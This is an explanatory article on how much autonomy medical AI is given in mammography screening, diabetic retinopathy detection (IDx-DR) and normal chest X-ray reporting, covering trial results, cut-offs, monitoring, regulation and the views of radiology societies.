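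The program's cut-off matched the specificity of an average radiologist in normal screening, and the study's radiologists moved towards it. In a real screening programme that might be an improvement, since they had been flagging a third of the healthy women. But whoever sets the cut-off also partly sets how the radiologists will read, even when the software only advises. A cut-off can also be wrong for a new clinic. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a test of Google's mammography AI at 12 sites in Britain's National Health Service, where it did not affect care. The researchers had to reset the cut-off because the new mammograms differed from the earlier ones.

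Radiologists do not always defer to AI. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a 2026 study, either an AI or a person gave the first reading and a radiologist gave the second. When the first reading was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the AI had made the mistake. But the AI raised more false alarms, so final decisions were less accurate overall, at 80.8% with an AI first reader and 85.0% with a human one. The radiologists were judging another reader's opinion, which may encourage more doubt than an on-screen suggestion that appears while they are still forming their own.

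### What the radiologist's last word guarantees

All the software in this history leaves the diagnosis to a radiologist. The benefit is that a qualified person looks at every mammogram and can overrule the software. In PRAIM, radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers among the mammograms that the software had tagged "normal". If no one had read those scans, the women would have been told that their results were normal.

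Limiting software to an assistive role does not guarantee that the radiologist and the software together do better than the radiologist alone. ImageChecker and Vara's safety net both only advise, and only after the radiologist has formed an opinion. Yet ImageChecker led to more biopsies for American women with no measurable benefit, while Vara's safety net probably finds cancers that two radiologists would have missed. This difference comes mostly from how many false alerts the radiologist has to sort through, which none of the proposed scales records.

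Calling software assistive also doesn't guarantee that radiologists will read each mammogram independently of it. Radiologists in PRAIM spent a median of 16 seconds on a mammogram tagged "normal" and 30 seconds on one with no tag. A reader who expects to find nothing is a weaker check on the software than the word "assistive" implies, though spending less time on these mammograms may be sensible. Eisemann and colleagues even suggest that the tag may put automation bias to good use by making radiologists less likely to recall healthy women.

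A low level of autonomy also doesn't specify how many doctors will read a mammogram. Women in the control group of MASAI had two readers, while many in the AI group had one because the software had scored their mammograms as low risk. The software assisted radiologists in reading the mammograms, but its score also determined whether a second radiologist would read them, replacing the rule that every woman had two readers.

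## How does an AI diagnose diabetic retinopathy without a doctor?

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a program that analyses photographs of the retina and returns a result without a clinician having to look at the images. In the mammography studies, by contrast, a radiologist always made the final decision. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, call IDx-DR the first autonomous diagnostic AI that the FDA had authorised in any field of medicine. Its Iowa-based maker, IDx, is now called Digital Diagnostics and sells the program as LumineticsCore.

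Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes does to the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. The vessels bulge, leak and bleed, and many patients notice nothing until they start to lose their sight. More than 24,000 Americans lose vision to it each year. Early treatment works well, so guidelines recommend regular eye examinations, but fewer than half of US patients were getting them on schedule when IDx ran its trial.

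### A visit, step by step

The test takes place where patients already go for diabetes care, usually a primary care clinic. It is only for adults with diabetes who have not been diagnosed with retinopathy. A member of the clinic's staff takes the photographs after a four-hour course and needs no previous experience of photographing eyes. They use a Topcon NW400 camera to take two pictures of each eye, one centred on the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and one on the macula, which provides sharp central vision. Patients usually don't need drops to widen their pupils.

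The clinic's computer sends the pictures to the company's server, where one algorithm checks whether they show the right part of the retina and whether the focus, colour and exposure are good enough. The operator gets the result in seconds and can try again while the patient is still in the chair. Under the trial's protocol, after three failed attempts the operator put in drops and could try up to three more times. About 65% of patients needed only one set of pictures, and 24% needed drops.

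A second algorithm then looks for disease, using separate detectors for typical signs such as tiny bulges in the vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits. Most of the detectors are neural networks, which the developers trained on more than a million small patches of retinal images. Another algorithm combines the detectors' outputs into one answer for the patient.

The doctor receives one of two results, quoted in Retinal Physician's *FDA Approves First AI Device to Detect Diabetic Retinopathy*. The first is "more than mild diabetic retinopathy detected: refer to an eye care professional". The second is negative, with advice to test again in 12 months. The US result does not grade the disease any further. In *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, a study at a German diabetes centre, the program used there sorts patients into four grades, from no retinopathy to severe.

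The doctor in the clinic explains the result and makes the referral. An eye specialist then examines the patient and decides on treatment.

Sometimes even the drops don't produce a usable picture. According to the FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, such a patient may have sight-threatening retinopathy or another problem such as a cataract. The clinic must test again at once or refer the patient. Like a level 3 car, the software detects that it cannot do the job and hands over to a person, but the eye specialist may take over weeks later, while a driver has only seconds.

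### The 2018 trial

IDx tested the program in 10 US primary care clinics between January and July 2017. The clinics enrolled 900 people aged 22 or over who had diabetes, no known retinopathy and no symptoms such as blurred vision or floaters. Staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures and ran the software.

A professional photographer then widened each patient's pupils and took stereo photographs that covered more than twice as much of the retina as the software's pictures. The photographer also took an optical coherence tomography (OCT) scan, which shows the retina in cross-section and reveals swelling. Readers at the Wisconsin Fundus Photograph Reading Center, which grades images for many eye trials, judged the images without knowing the software's answers. Three of them graded the photographs, and the majority decided the grade. A patient counted as having more than mild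 disease if either eye reached level 35 on the standard severity scale or had swelling at the macula.

According to the University of Iowa Research Park (2018), Michael Abràmoff, the trial's first author, was the founder and president of IDx, which paid for the trial. To limit the company's influence, an outside contractor locked the software before the first patient enrolled and denied IDx access to the software and the results until the trial ended.

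| Measure | Result | 95% confidence interval | Preset target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% | 85% |
| Specificity | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% | 82.5% |
| Patients with usable images | 96.1% | 94.6% to 97.3% | None among the main outcomes |

These figures come from the 819 patients who had both a result from the software and a complete grading. Forty others had no complete grading. Abràmoff and colleagues calculated that if the software had been wrong about all of them, sensitivity would have been 80.7% and specificity 89.8%.

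The statistical test compared the results with figures below the trial's targets: 75% for sensitivity and 77.5% for specificity. The trial therefore gives strong evidence that the software catches more than 75% of cases, but the true sensitivity could still be 82% or 83%, since the confidence interval starts below the 85% target. Specificity was well above its target.

An earlier, almost identical version had reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory set of images. Abràmoff and colleagues expected a lower sensitivity in the clinics, because the laboratory experts had judged the same pictures as the software, while in the clinics it was compared with experts who could see more of the eye. Doctors also missed cases when judged by the same standard. In three earlier studies, ophthalmologists who looked into the eye with a lens found 33%, 34% and 73% of cases.

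### What happens to 1,000 patients?

The outcome for a clinic depends on prevalence, the share of its patients who have the disease. In the trial 198 of 819 patients had more than mild retinopathy, about 24%, but the investigators had deliberately recruited people with poorly controlled blood sugar to get enough cases. Among the 500 patients who enrolled in the ordinary way, 97 had it, or 19.4%. For 1,000 patients like those 500:

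patients with a result: 1,000 × 0.961 = 961

with the disease: 961 × 0.194 ≈ 186, of whom the software finds 186 × 0.872 ≈ 162

without the disease: 961 − 186 = 775, of whom the software clears 775 × 0.907 ≈ 703

The table repeats the calculation for a prevalence of 12.2%, the share of people in England's national eye screening programme who have retinopathy that needs referral, which is a similar but not identical category.

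| Per 1,000 patients | Prevalence 19.4% | Prevalence 12.2% |
|---|---|---|
| No result, so retested or referred | 39 | 39 |
| Disease found | 162 | 102 |
| Disease missed | 24 | 15 |
| Referred needlessly | 72 | 78 |
| Correctly cleared | 703 | 766 |

About seven in ten positive results are correct at the higher prevalence, and fewer than six in ten at the lower one. About one in 30 patients with a negative result would have the disease at the higher prevalence, and one in 50 at the lower. These calculations assume that the disease is as common among patients whose pictures are unusable as among the rest. In the trial it was a little more common among them, at 10 of 33.

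Most of the missed patients would have moderate disease. Going by the photographs, the software missed 25 patients in the trial, and only one of them had retinopathy or swelling that threatened their sight. When OCT scans were also used to identify sight-threatening disease, because they pick up swelling that photographs do not show, the software missed four of 51 patients who had it.

Suppose the clinic had no software and told all 1,000 patients to see a specialist. If half of them went, specialists would see about 97 of the 194 people with the disease. If the specialists caught 73% of those cases, the best of the earlier figures, they would find 71, compared with 162 for the software. The comparison is rough, since the half who go may not be typical and a specialist would also look for other diseases. But the software's advantage comes largely from testing people who would otherwise have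 had no examination.

### Why the FDA accepted it

No earlier device did what IDx-DR did, so IDx could not get 510(k) clearance and instead used the De Novo route, which is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. The FDA created a class II device type for it, the "retinal diagnostic software device". The eCFR definition covers software for "diagnostic screening to identify retinal diseases or conditions" and does not require a clinician to interpret the images. Companies developing autonomous products in this field can now use IDx-DR as a precedent.

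Several features of the task made the decision easier. The software looks for one disease, which has visible signs and a severity scale that specialists had already agreed on. Its operating domain is small and easy to check, because it covers only adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, photographed with a specific camera. The trial excluded people with symptoms, and the FDA's summary describes the product as being for patients without them.

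Errors also do limited damage, because a positive result leads only to an eye examination. A false alarm means a trip and some worry for the patient, but guidelines recommend an annual examination anyway, and the specialist will find that no treatment is needed. A missed case is more serious. A later test would come too late for a missed brain haemorrhage, but the FDA reasoned that retinopathy progresses slowly, so the next test offers another chance to find it.

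The second test is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. In a separate study, operators put 24 people through the whole procedure ten times each, and 23 got the same answer every time. A patient whose signs are too faint for the software this year will therefore probably get the same wrong answer until the disease gets worse. The FDA also expected regular visits to an eye specialist to catch some missed cases, but the main argument for the software is that many patients do not make those visits.

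The evidence matched the intended use more closely than it had for computer-aided detection in mammography. IDx tested the software alone, in the kind of clinic that would buy it, with the kind of staff who would run it. The rules for this type of device now require such testing from every applicant, along with a training programme for operators and data on how much results vary between operators and cameras.

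*Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, a 2026 review, reports that the manufacturer takes on liability by contract instead of the clinicians, an arrangement it calls "innovative but exceptional". A family doctor who cannot read a retinal photograph would have little reason to buy the product if they were liable for its mistakes. The FDA did not assess this term of sale, and it states in its standard clearance letters that it does not evaluate "contract liability warranties". Another manufacturer could sell a similar product without accepting liability.

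### Later systems and the billing code

By July 2026 the FDA had authorised four such products in eight decisions, some of them for new versions, according to Innolitics' *PIB · Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Device*.

| Product | First US authorisation | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR, now LumineticsCore | April 2018 | 87.2% | 90.7% |
| EyeArt (Eyenuk) | August 2020 | 96.0% | 88.0% |
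| AEYE-DS (AEYE Health) | November 2022 | 93.0% | 91.4% |
| iPredict-DR (iHealthScreen) | July 2026 | 85.6% | 91.8% |

The EyeArt figures come from Hutton (2024), *Study examines the use of AI–based detection of diabetic retinopathy*, and the AEYE-DS figures come from Innolitics' *K221183*. Each company tested its own product on its own patients, so the table is not a ranking.

The newer products mostly make the test easier to give. AEYE-DS needs one photograph per eye instead of two. In 2024 it became the first of these products to work with a handheld camera, as reported in Retinal Physician's *FDA Clears AI Device for Portable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*. The makers of iPredict-DR expect users to train themselves within half an hour. If the pictures are too poor to analyse, its report recommends seeing an eye specialist. All four products still look only for diabetic retinopathy.

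Independent comparisons have found large differences in accuracy between products. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* describes one in which seven algorithms analysed the same images from about 24,000 US veterans, with sensitivity ranging from 51% to 86%. In another, eight European-certified systems analysed about 200,000 screening visits in London. They detected between 83.7% and 98.7% of cases that needed referral, but also flagged between 4.3% and 61.4% of people with no visible retinopathy.

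In January 2021 doctors got a billing code for the test, CPT 92229. Noridian, a contractor that processes Medicare claims, describes it as covering "point-of-care autonomous analysis and report". At first each contractor set its own price. Several paid $54.51, but the one for Kentucky and Ohio paid less, according to the American Academy of Ophthalmology's *Medicare Carrier Underprices New AI Screening Code*. Medicare later set a national rate, which Digital Diagnostics called a "historic decision".

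### Do more people get examined and treated?

The clearest randomised evidence that autonomous AI increases eye examinations comes from young people. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of 164 patients aged 8 to 21 at a diabetes centre. They were randomly assigned to either an AI examination during their visit or a referral to an eye specialist with some teaching about why the examination mattered. Within six months, everyone in the AI group had had an eye examination, compared with 22% of the others. The participants were younger than the adults for whom IDx-DR is labelled.

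A test on the spot will nearly always beat a referral on this measure, so follow-up after an abnormal result is more informative. The AI result was abnormal for 25 of the 81 patients, and 16 of those 25 then saw an eye specialist. In *Report of the 2023 Mary Tyler Moore Vision Initiative Workshop*, Risa Wolf put retinopathy at about 5% of young people with type 1 diabetes and 9% of those with type 2. The 31% abnormal rate is far higher, so many of the 25 probably had false alarms or unreadable pictures.

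A trial in Rwanda tested whether patients are more likely to attend a referral appointment if they get their results immediately. Of 827 patients, 275 needed referral according to the AI, and the investigators randomised these patients to get their results at once or wait for human graders. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* reports that 51.5% of those told at once attended the appointment, compared with 39.6% of those who waited, a difference that only just reached statistical significance.

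*Artificial Intelligence for DR detection in LMICs*, from the International Centre for Eye Health, describes a larger trial of 2,378 people at 24 hospitals in Tanzania. In the usual pathway, a health worker at a hospital graded the pictures and patients got their results by phone weeks later. In the AI pathway, patients got a result and face-to-face advice the same day. Among those who needed a specialist, 35.9% of the AI group and 18.2% of the other group went to one within eight weeks. Those who went did so after an average of 11 days in the AI group and 37 days in the other. The trial cannot separate the effect of the software from that of the same-day advice, which a fast human grader could also have made possible.

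These trials counted visits. They did not follow patients for long enough to find out how many kept their sight.

Few American patients have had the test. Hutton describes a study of the records of nearly five million people with diabetes at 62 US healthcare organisations, which found that doctors had billed for the AI examination of 0.09% of them. The rate was almost the same in 2023 (58.6 per 100,000 patients) as in 2021 (58), while older remote imaging, in which people read the pictures, nearly tripled. More than 80% of the AI patients lived in the South, and almost half were Black, compared with about a quarter of patients who had other kinds of imaging. There were only 3,440 AI patients, so a few busy clinics could account for that pattern.

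That count ends in 2023. The 2026 review reports the manufacturer's figure of more than 1,000 clinics, which suggests growth, but a clinic may test anywhere from two patients a month to 20 a day. Cost and staffing still limit use. In October 2026, Grayson Armstrong, an ophthalmologist at Massachusetts Eye and Ear, described many of the tools as expensive and hard to implement (Steinzor and Armstrong (2026), in *Using AI to Advance Equity in Eye Care*). Although no doctor has to interpret the photographs, someone still has to take them, and overwhelmed clinics often lack the time.

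England's national screening programme got results without autonomous AI. It invites people with diabetes to have retinal photographs, which trained human graders read. In 2017–18 it screened 2.2 million people, an uptake of 82.7%. By 2009–10 retinopathy was no longer the leading cause of certified blindness among working-age adults in England. That is a much stronger outcome than has been demonstrated for any AI product so far, though it relied on a national invitation system that the US does not have.

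### Three objections

A specialist examining an eye may notice glaucoma or macular degeneration, but IDx-DR does not report either. In the trial, the readers found an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, in 11 patients, and the software referred only five of them. Of 26 patients with signs linked to macular degeneration, it referred 13. The rest got a negative result, which was correct for retinopathy but could easily lead a patient to think their eyes were healthy.

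Abràmoff and colleagues reply that there was no good evidence for screening the general population for these diseases, unlike retinopathy. The label also warns that the test does not screen for glaucoma and that patients should see an eye specialist for that. This answer is sound for patients who would have had no examination, but poor for a patient who used to see a specialist every year and stops because the clinic now has a camera. The trials above did not measure how often that happens. The FDA's device database, *TPLC*, lists one adverse event for this type of device, in 2025, with the codes for glaucoma and raised eye pressure but no description of the circumstances. A single entry is little reassurance, because missed disease rarely produces a report and few people had taken the test.

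Unusable images are a second problem. Just under 4% of patients in the American trial got no result, but the rate can be higher elsewhere. In a Thai study of another deep learning system, the software rejected between 8% and 39% of images, and poor lighting was one of the causes. Sending every patient without a result to a specialist is safe, but if a third of patients are referred this way, a clinic may fill the specialists' appointments with people whose images were rejected only because the room was too dark. Patients with cloudy lenses are also the most likely to get no result, so the people the software helps least are often older.

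The most serious objection is that patients can get the right answer and never reach a specialist. In the example with 162 correct positive results, 58 people would not see one if they behaved like the young Americans in Wolf and colleagues' trial, and 104 would not if they behaved like the Tanzanians. Both numbers are well above the 24 people whose disease the software misses. The settings differ too much for a forecast, but the comparison suggests that a better way of getting people to appointments would save more eyes than a more accurate algorithm. In the software's defense, attendance was even lower in the control groups. Treatment also has to be available. Under the Wilson and Jungner criteria, a long-standing set of screening principles, health services should be able to diagnose and treat a disease before they screen for it.

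### Is this full autonomy?

IDx-DR is the usual example of a fully autonomous medical AI, and the description is accurate for one step. The software interprets the photographs without a person, and the patient receives its result unchanged.

People still do the other steps. A doctor decides the patient should have the test, an assistant takes the pictures, and the doctor passes on the result. A specialist makes the full diagnosis and treats the disease. The 2026 review describes the program's job as picking out patients for referral, and FDA rules require these products' labels to warn that they provide "a screening diagnosis only".

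Calling the system "fully autonomous" is therefore an overstatement, because it suggests a machine that can handle the work of an eye clinic. This one answers a single yes-or-no question about people who seem well. "Autonomous" is fair if the task is also stated. The FDA's intended use is roughly the autonomous detection of more than mild retinopathy in adults with diabetes and no earlier retinopathy diagnosis, using photographs from a particular camera.

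## Can AI report normal scans without a radiologist?

Two products have European certificates that allow them to report normal scans without a radiologist. ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, has had one for chest X-rays since 2022, and Vara's breast screening software received one in September 2026. Both close the scans they rate clearly normal and send all the others to a radiologist, which is called autonomous normal reporting.

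Reporting a scan as normal can be harder than the retinal test, which checks for one disease. A normal chest X-ray report means the image shows no tumour, fracture, fluid, collapsed lung or anything else the patient's doctor should know about. Breast screening is closer to the retinal test because the radiologist is looking for one disease.

### Setting the cut-off

The software counts a scan as clearly normal if the scan's score falls below the developer's cut-off. The cut-off has to be very low because a patient with disease whose scan falls below it gets a normal report that nobody checks. Many scans just above the cut-off are also normal, but sending them to a radiologist only takes extra time.

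Suppose a screening programme takes 100,000 mammograms, and 700 of the women have cancer. The software clears 60% of the cancer-free scans and 2% of the cancers:

cancer-free scans closed: 99,300 × 0.60 = 59,580

cancers closed: 700 × 0.02 = 14

all scans closed: 59,594

About one closed scan in 4,260 comes from a woman with cancer, compared with one in 143 among all the scans. If two radiologists normally read every mammogram, the programme saves 119,188 of its 200,000 readings. The number of missed cancers comes from a short formula:

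missed cancers = scans × prevalence × (1 − sensitivity) = 100,000 × 0.007 × (1 − 0.98) = 14

Sensitivity here is the share of cancers that the software leaves for a radiologist. The formula does not include the share of healthy women the software clears. Clearing more of them would save more work and lower the "one in 4,260" rate, but the same 14 women would still get a wrong result. A programme choosing a cut-off therefore needs both the number of missed cancers and their rate among closed scans. The table adds two more invented cut-offs.

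| Cut-off | Cancer-free scans closed | Cancers closed | Cancers among closed scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 39,720 (40%) | 7 (1%) | 1 in 5,675 |
| Middle | 59,580 (60%) | 14 (2%) | 1 in 4,257 |
| Loose | 74,475 (75%) | 35 (5%) | 1 in 2,129 |

Prevalence also affects how many cancers the software misses. If it used the middle cut-off on 100,000 women with symptoms, 5% of whom had cancer, it would report 100 cancers as normal instead of 14.

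### What a radiologist would have caught

The software causes only some of the programme's 14 missed cancers, because radiologists miss cancers too. They probably miss a larger share of those that software rates clearly normal, since many of these are faint or invisible on the image. If two radiologists would have found five of the 14, the software delays the diagnosis for five women, and the other nine would have had a normal report anyway.

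Once nobody reads the scans, it is hard to measure how many cancers a radiologist would have found. PRAIM offers a rough guide because its radiologists still read every mammogram. They found 20 cancers in mammograms that Vara's software had tagged "normal", a little over 1% of the cancers detected in the AI group. They could see the tag, though, and might have found more without it.

The software might also help radiologists find more of the remaining cancers by leaving them fewer scans to read. In the example, they still read 40,406 mammograms, which include 686 cancers. If they found one more of every hundred of these cancers, they would find about seven extra, which is more than the five lost. Only a trial could show whether this would happen.

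### Chest X-rays in Copenhagen

*Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2023) tested a commercial program, which AuntMinnie identifies as ChestLink, on chest X-rays that four hospitals in the Copenhagen region took of 1,529 adults in January 2020. Three chest radiologists judged what each image showed, and the researchers compared the program's results with the radiologists' judgments and the hospital's original report.

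ChestLink rated 120 of the 429 normal X-rays (28%) as clearly normal, but these were only 7.8% of all the X-rays. It flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays (99.1%) and 616 of the 617 with critical findings. The hospital reports had identified 72.3% of the abnormal X-rays and 93.5% of the critical ones.

This comparison favours the software. ChestLink only had to avoid calling an abnormal X-ray normal, and it sent more than nine in ten of the X-rays to a radiologist. A program that flagged every image would have a sensitivity of 100%. The study also counted minor and long-standing changes as abnormal, though a radiologist may see an old scar and leave it out of the report because it doesn't matter. The figures for critical findings are a better guide. The hospital reports missed 39 of 597, while ChestLink would have reported one of 617 as normal.

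ChestLink would have reported 130 X-rays as normal, including the ten abnormal ones, so one in 13 of its normal reports would have been wrong by this strict definition. This error rate is much higher than in the mammogram example, mainly because 72% of these patients had an abnormal X-ray.

RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-Rays* describes a second Danish study, published in 2024, with 1,961 patients from four hospitals. Its definition of "unremarkable" was looser and included X-rays with certain harmless findings. The researchers used a commercial tool outside its label, converted its output into a single score, and compared several cut-offs. The table's 2024 counts are calculated from the published percentages.

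| Study and cut-off | Normal or unremarkable X-rays closed | Abnormal X-rays closed | Errors among closed X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, ChestLink | 120 of 429 | 10 of 1,100 | 1 in 13 |
| 2024, sensitivity 99.9% | about 179 of 730 | about 1 of 1,231 | about 1 in 180 |
| 2024, sensitivity 98% | about 385 of 730 | about 25 of 1,231 | about 1 in 16 |

At the loosest of these cut-offs, the software would have reported about a fifth of all the X-rays as normal without a radiologist, with fewer critical misses than in the hospital reports. But its mistakes were, on average, more serious for the patient than the radiologists'. Louis Plesner, the lead author, thinks this is because radiologists consider the patient's situation when they read an image, and the software does not. Plesner concluded that software issuing normal reports has to be more sensitive than a radiologist.

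Two patients show why it matters what the radiologist would have seen. A 49-year-old woman had a faint rib fracture that the software missed at every cut-off, but the hospital report had missed it too, so closing her X-ray as normal would have changed nothing. A 67-year-old woman had a tumour that looked like a harmless thickening of the lining of the lung. The radiologist reported it and referred her for a CT scan, but the software would have closed her X-ray at the 98% cut-off, though not at 99%.

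Both studies used old X-rays, so no patient received a report from the software. Plesner wanted researchers to try one of these cut-offs in practice before hospitals adopted the method widely. Some of that work has begun in Britain. In *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026) ran another company's product at five National Health Service (NHS) hospital sites in a "silent" trial, meaning the results did not affect patients' care.

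### Who uses ChestLink?

Leiden University Medical Centre in the Netherlands has worked with Oxipit since 2018 and still does not let ChestLink report alone. According to Oxipit's own case study, the hospital tested the program on about 20,000 chest X-rays, and the program could have reported 15–20% of them alone at a sensitivity of 99.9%. But the hospital understands Dutch law and the EU's AI Act to require that a doctor confirm a diagnosis before it goes to the patient or the referring doctor.

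The department reads 80 to 100 chest X-rays a day, at three to four minutes each. Closing 15–20% of them would save about 30 to 80 minutes a day, and less while a doctor has to confirm each result. Leiden is considering a looser cut-off to raise that share, and early pilots are testing whether radiographers or physician assistants could do the checking.

Kaunas City Polyclinic in Lithuania uses ChestLink for check-ups of employees, drivers and people going to work abroad. AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxipit secures Lithuanian ChestLink contract* reports that healthy patients can go home soon after the X-ray, but does not specify whether a radiologist looks at the image later. Few of these patients are likely to be ill, so the software suits them better than those in the Copenhagen hospitals.

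A hospital that buys ChestLink first runs it on its own past X-rays, sometimes two years' worth, to see what share it could safely report without a radiologist. Oxipit, which developed ChestLink, claims between 15% and 40%. The Swedish imaging company Sectra has since bought Oxipit. In *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI*, Sectra recommends ChestLink for departments that already use a "semi-autonomous" version, with a radiologist checking, and are ready to take normal X-rays off the radiologists' list.

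### Vara's certificate

Vara's certificate is limited to organised screening of the general population and excludes women with symptoms, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*. At least one radiologist still reads each exam that the software does not clear.

Vara cites PRAIM as support, but PRAIM tested software that assisted two human readers, not what happens when nobody reads the closed scans. The Next Web points out that this does not make the certificate unsound, since a notified body assessed the product, although Vara has not named that body. Programmes considering the software still lack a large published trial of it as they would use it.

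Vara attributes the certificate mainly to its monitoring system, ATMON, which it also presents as the human oversight that the EU AI Act requires. At each site, ATMON tracks how the cut-off is working, changes in the mammography machines, the state of the system, and the cancer detection and recall rates. If these move outside set limits, radiologists at that site go back to reading every scan. Radiologists are therefore the fallback, as the driver is at level 3, but they take over a whole site at a time. ATMON does not pass them an individual scan that the software has wrongly rated as clearly normal.

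Vara does not expect any programme to switch immediately. The company says more than 60% of Germany's organised screening already runs on its software, so installing the new function may be the easier step. AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage* notes that use of the function depends on national guidelines, and until now there was no autonomous product for those guidelines to cover.

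### Monitoring scans that nobody reads

Some faults would show up quickly. If a new mammography machine changed the images and the software began closing 65% of scans instead of 60%, a site could detect the shift within about 1,000 scans.

A rise in missed cancers is much harder to detect. Suppose a fault doubled the software's misses in the example from 14 to 28. If radiologists normally find 80% of the 700 cancers, they find about 560 a year, and chance alone typically moves that number up or down by about 24. A drop of up to 14 would not stand out, even in a programme with 100,000 women, and the drop at a single site would be smaller. Some of the missed cancers would later be diagnosed as interval cancers, but that could take months or years.

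Nash, Vaz and colleagues suggest in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (2026) that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays the software has closed. They point out that the usual check, comparing the software's result with the radiologist's report, is impossible when there is no such report. Random checks could work well for chest X-rays, because if one in 16 closed X-rays were abnormal, a sample of 500 would contain about 31 mistakes. But in the mammogram example, radiologists checking 5% of the closed scans would read 2,980 and could expect to find less than one cancer.

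A screening programme would therefore learn most about the software's mistakes while radiologists still read every scan, before letting it report alone. Vara says it has tracked every case since its first clinical use in Germany in 2019. That is the right kind of record, but it is the company's own. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Regulating the use of AI in healthcare* (2026) calls for a single national monitoring system for the NHS, partly because some health professionals will worry about vendors "marking their own homework".

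### The United States and Britain

The FDA does not appear to have authorised any software to report radiology scans without a radiologist. The retinal products are the nearest American precedent. Hall (2026) reports that in June 2026 the FDA gave a breakthrough designation to Aidoc's First Read, which drafts chest X-ray reports. The designation does not permit Aidoc to sell the product, and a radiologist would still have to approve each report.

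According to Sectra, ChestLink's certificate allows it to be sold within the European Economic Area. Nash and colleagues explain that Britain's rules on medical radiation currently require a human operator to sign the final report, so autonomous reporting is illegal there however accurate it is. They also interpret data protection law as giving patients a right to opt out, so a hospital would need another way to report the scans of patients who did.

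### Why radiologists' societies objected

In February 2020, the FDA held a two-day public workshop, *Evolving Role of Artificial Intelligence in Radiological Imaging*, which covered devices meant to automate the diagnostic workflow. Afterwards, Howard Fleishon, who chaired the American College of Radiology (ACR), and Bruce Haffty, who chaired RSNA, wrote to the FDA asking it to hold off on authorising autonomous AI.

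Their objections, as Ridley reported in *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*, were mostly practical. Hospitals use many different scanners and settings, and published research suggested that algorithms often did poorly on varied groups of patients. Nobody had a reliable way to ensure that an algorithm kept working over the years. Software replacing doctors would also have to be as safe as they are, and as good at considering context and noticing things nobody had asked about. Fleishon and Haffty thought this was "a long way off".

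Radiologists asked the FDA to wait until hospitals had used supervised AI more widely before allowing AI to work without supervision, according to Oakes (2020), in *Radiologists to FDA*. They also asked for tests on data from many sites and for labels that specify which equipment the software works with. These demands are reasonable, and a company could meet them. Monitoring like Vara's partly addresses the worry about performance over time, but it doesn't tell the software about the patient's symptoms and history. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is normal. A radiologist who reads the request might recommend one, but a program that sees only the image would not. The patient's own doctor could still order the scan, but may take a normal report as reassurance.

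Fleishon and Haffty did support one kind of autonomous AI, software that would look for undiagnosed chronic disease, such as emphysema, fatty liver or osteoporosis, on scans taken for other reasons and send its findings to the patient's care team. A radiologist would still read the scan for its original purpose. If the software missed a case of osteoporosis, the patient would be no worse off than if it hadn't been used, whereas when software reports scans without a radiologist, no radiologist has the chance to find a disease it missed.

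In 2024 the ACR and RSNA joined the Canadian, European, and Australian and New Zealand societies in a statement that sets conditions for autonomous AI and does not ask regulators to wait. The statement, *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), calls for strict performance standards, continuous monitoring before any autonomous use, staff who know how the software can fail, and a simple way to switch it off. An Tang, who had presented the Canadian scale to MPs, was a co-author.

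Brady and colleagues also acknowledge that monitoring finds errors late, because the software may go on giving wrong results until there are enough data to reveal them. For earlier warning, they suggest checking whether a new scan resembles the training data and running several AI models on it to see if they disagree. The second check will not catch a cancer that all the models miss, which may well happen if it is faint. In their view, monitoring systems for this purpose were "not yet mature", and most hospitals could not afford to build their own.

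The Australian and New Zealand college, RANZCR, took a firmer position later that year. Its *Autonomous AI Position Paper* (2024) supports keeping a human in the loop, and in a September overview RANZCR (2024) said professionals must stay involved in decisions "no matter how advanced the AI". No level of accuracy could meet that condition, although RANZCR had endorsed the five-society statement, which described conditions under which autonomous AI might be acceptable. RANZCR needs to base its position on responsibility or on what patients are owed, because better software would eventually overcome an objection based on errors.

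In January 2026 Britain's Royal College of Radiologists called autonomous AI "not currently permissible or well-evidenced" but thought it could play a greater role in time. The college wants evidence requirements to rise with the software's autonomy and its possible effect on the patient. It also wants a national discussion of liability, including models in which the manufacturer alone is liable for autonomous tools.

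### The case for delegation

Radiologists cannot keep up with the work in many places. Nash and colleagues put Britain's shortage of radiologists at 30%, rising to 40% by 2028, with about 330,000 X-rays waiting more than 30 days for a report. Without the software, patients in that queue would wait about a month or more for a radiologist's opinion. Brady and colleagues accept that the ethical question is hard in communities with few radiologists, where software that lacks human judgement may be the only way to get a scan read.

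Software that assists radiologists has mostly not reduced their workload. The Royal College of Radiologists reports that using AI had no effect on workload in 56% of British radiology departments and increased it in 37%. If a radiologist has to read every scan anyway, considering the AI's opinion takes extra time.

The strongest argument for closing scans is that so many of them are normal. The share varies a great deal, however:

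| Scans | Share that were normal |
|---|---|
| Screening mammograms, according to Vara | About 97% |
| X-rays requested by British GPs and outpatient clinics | 88% |
| Chest X-rays at Leiden | About half |
| Chest X-rays from a mix of British sources | 45% |
| Chest X-rays at the Copenhagen hospitals, strict definition | 28% |

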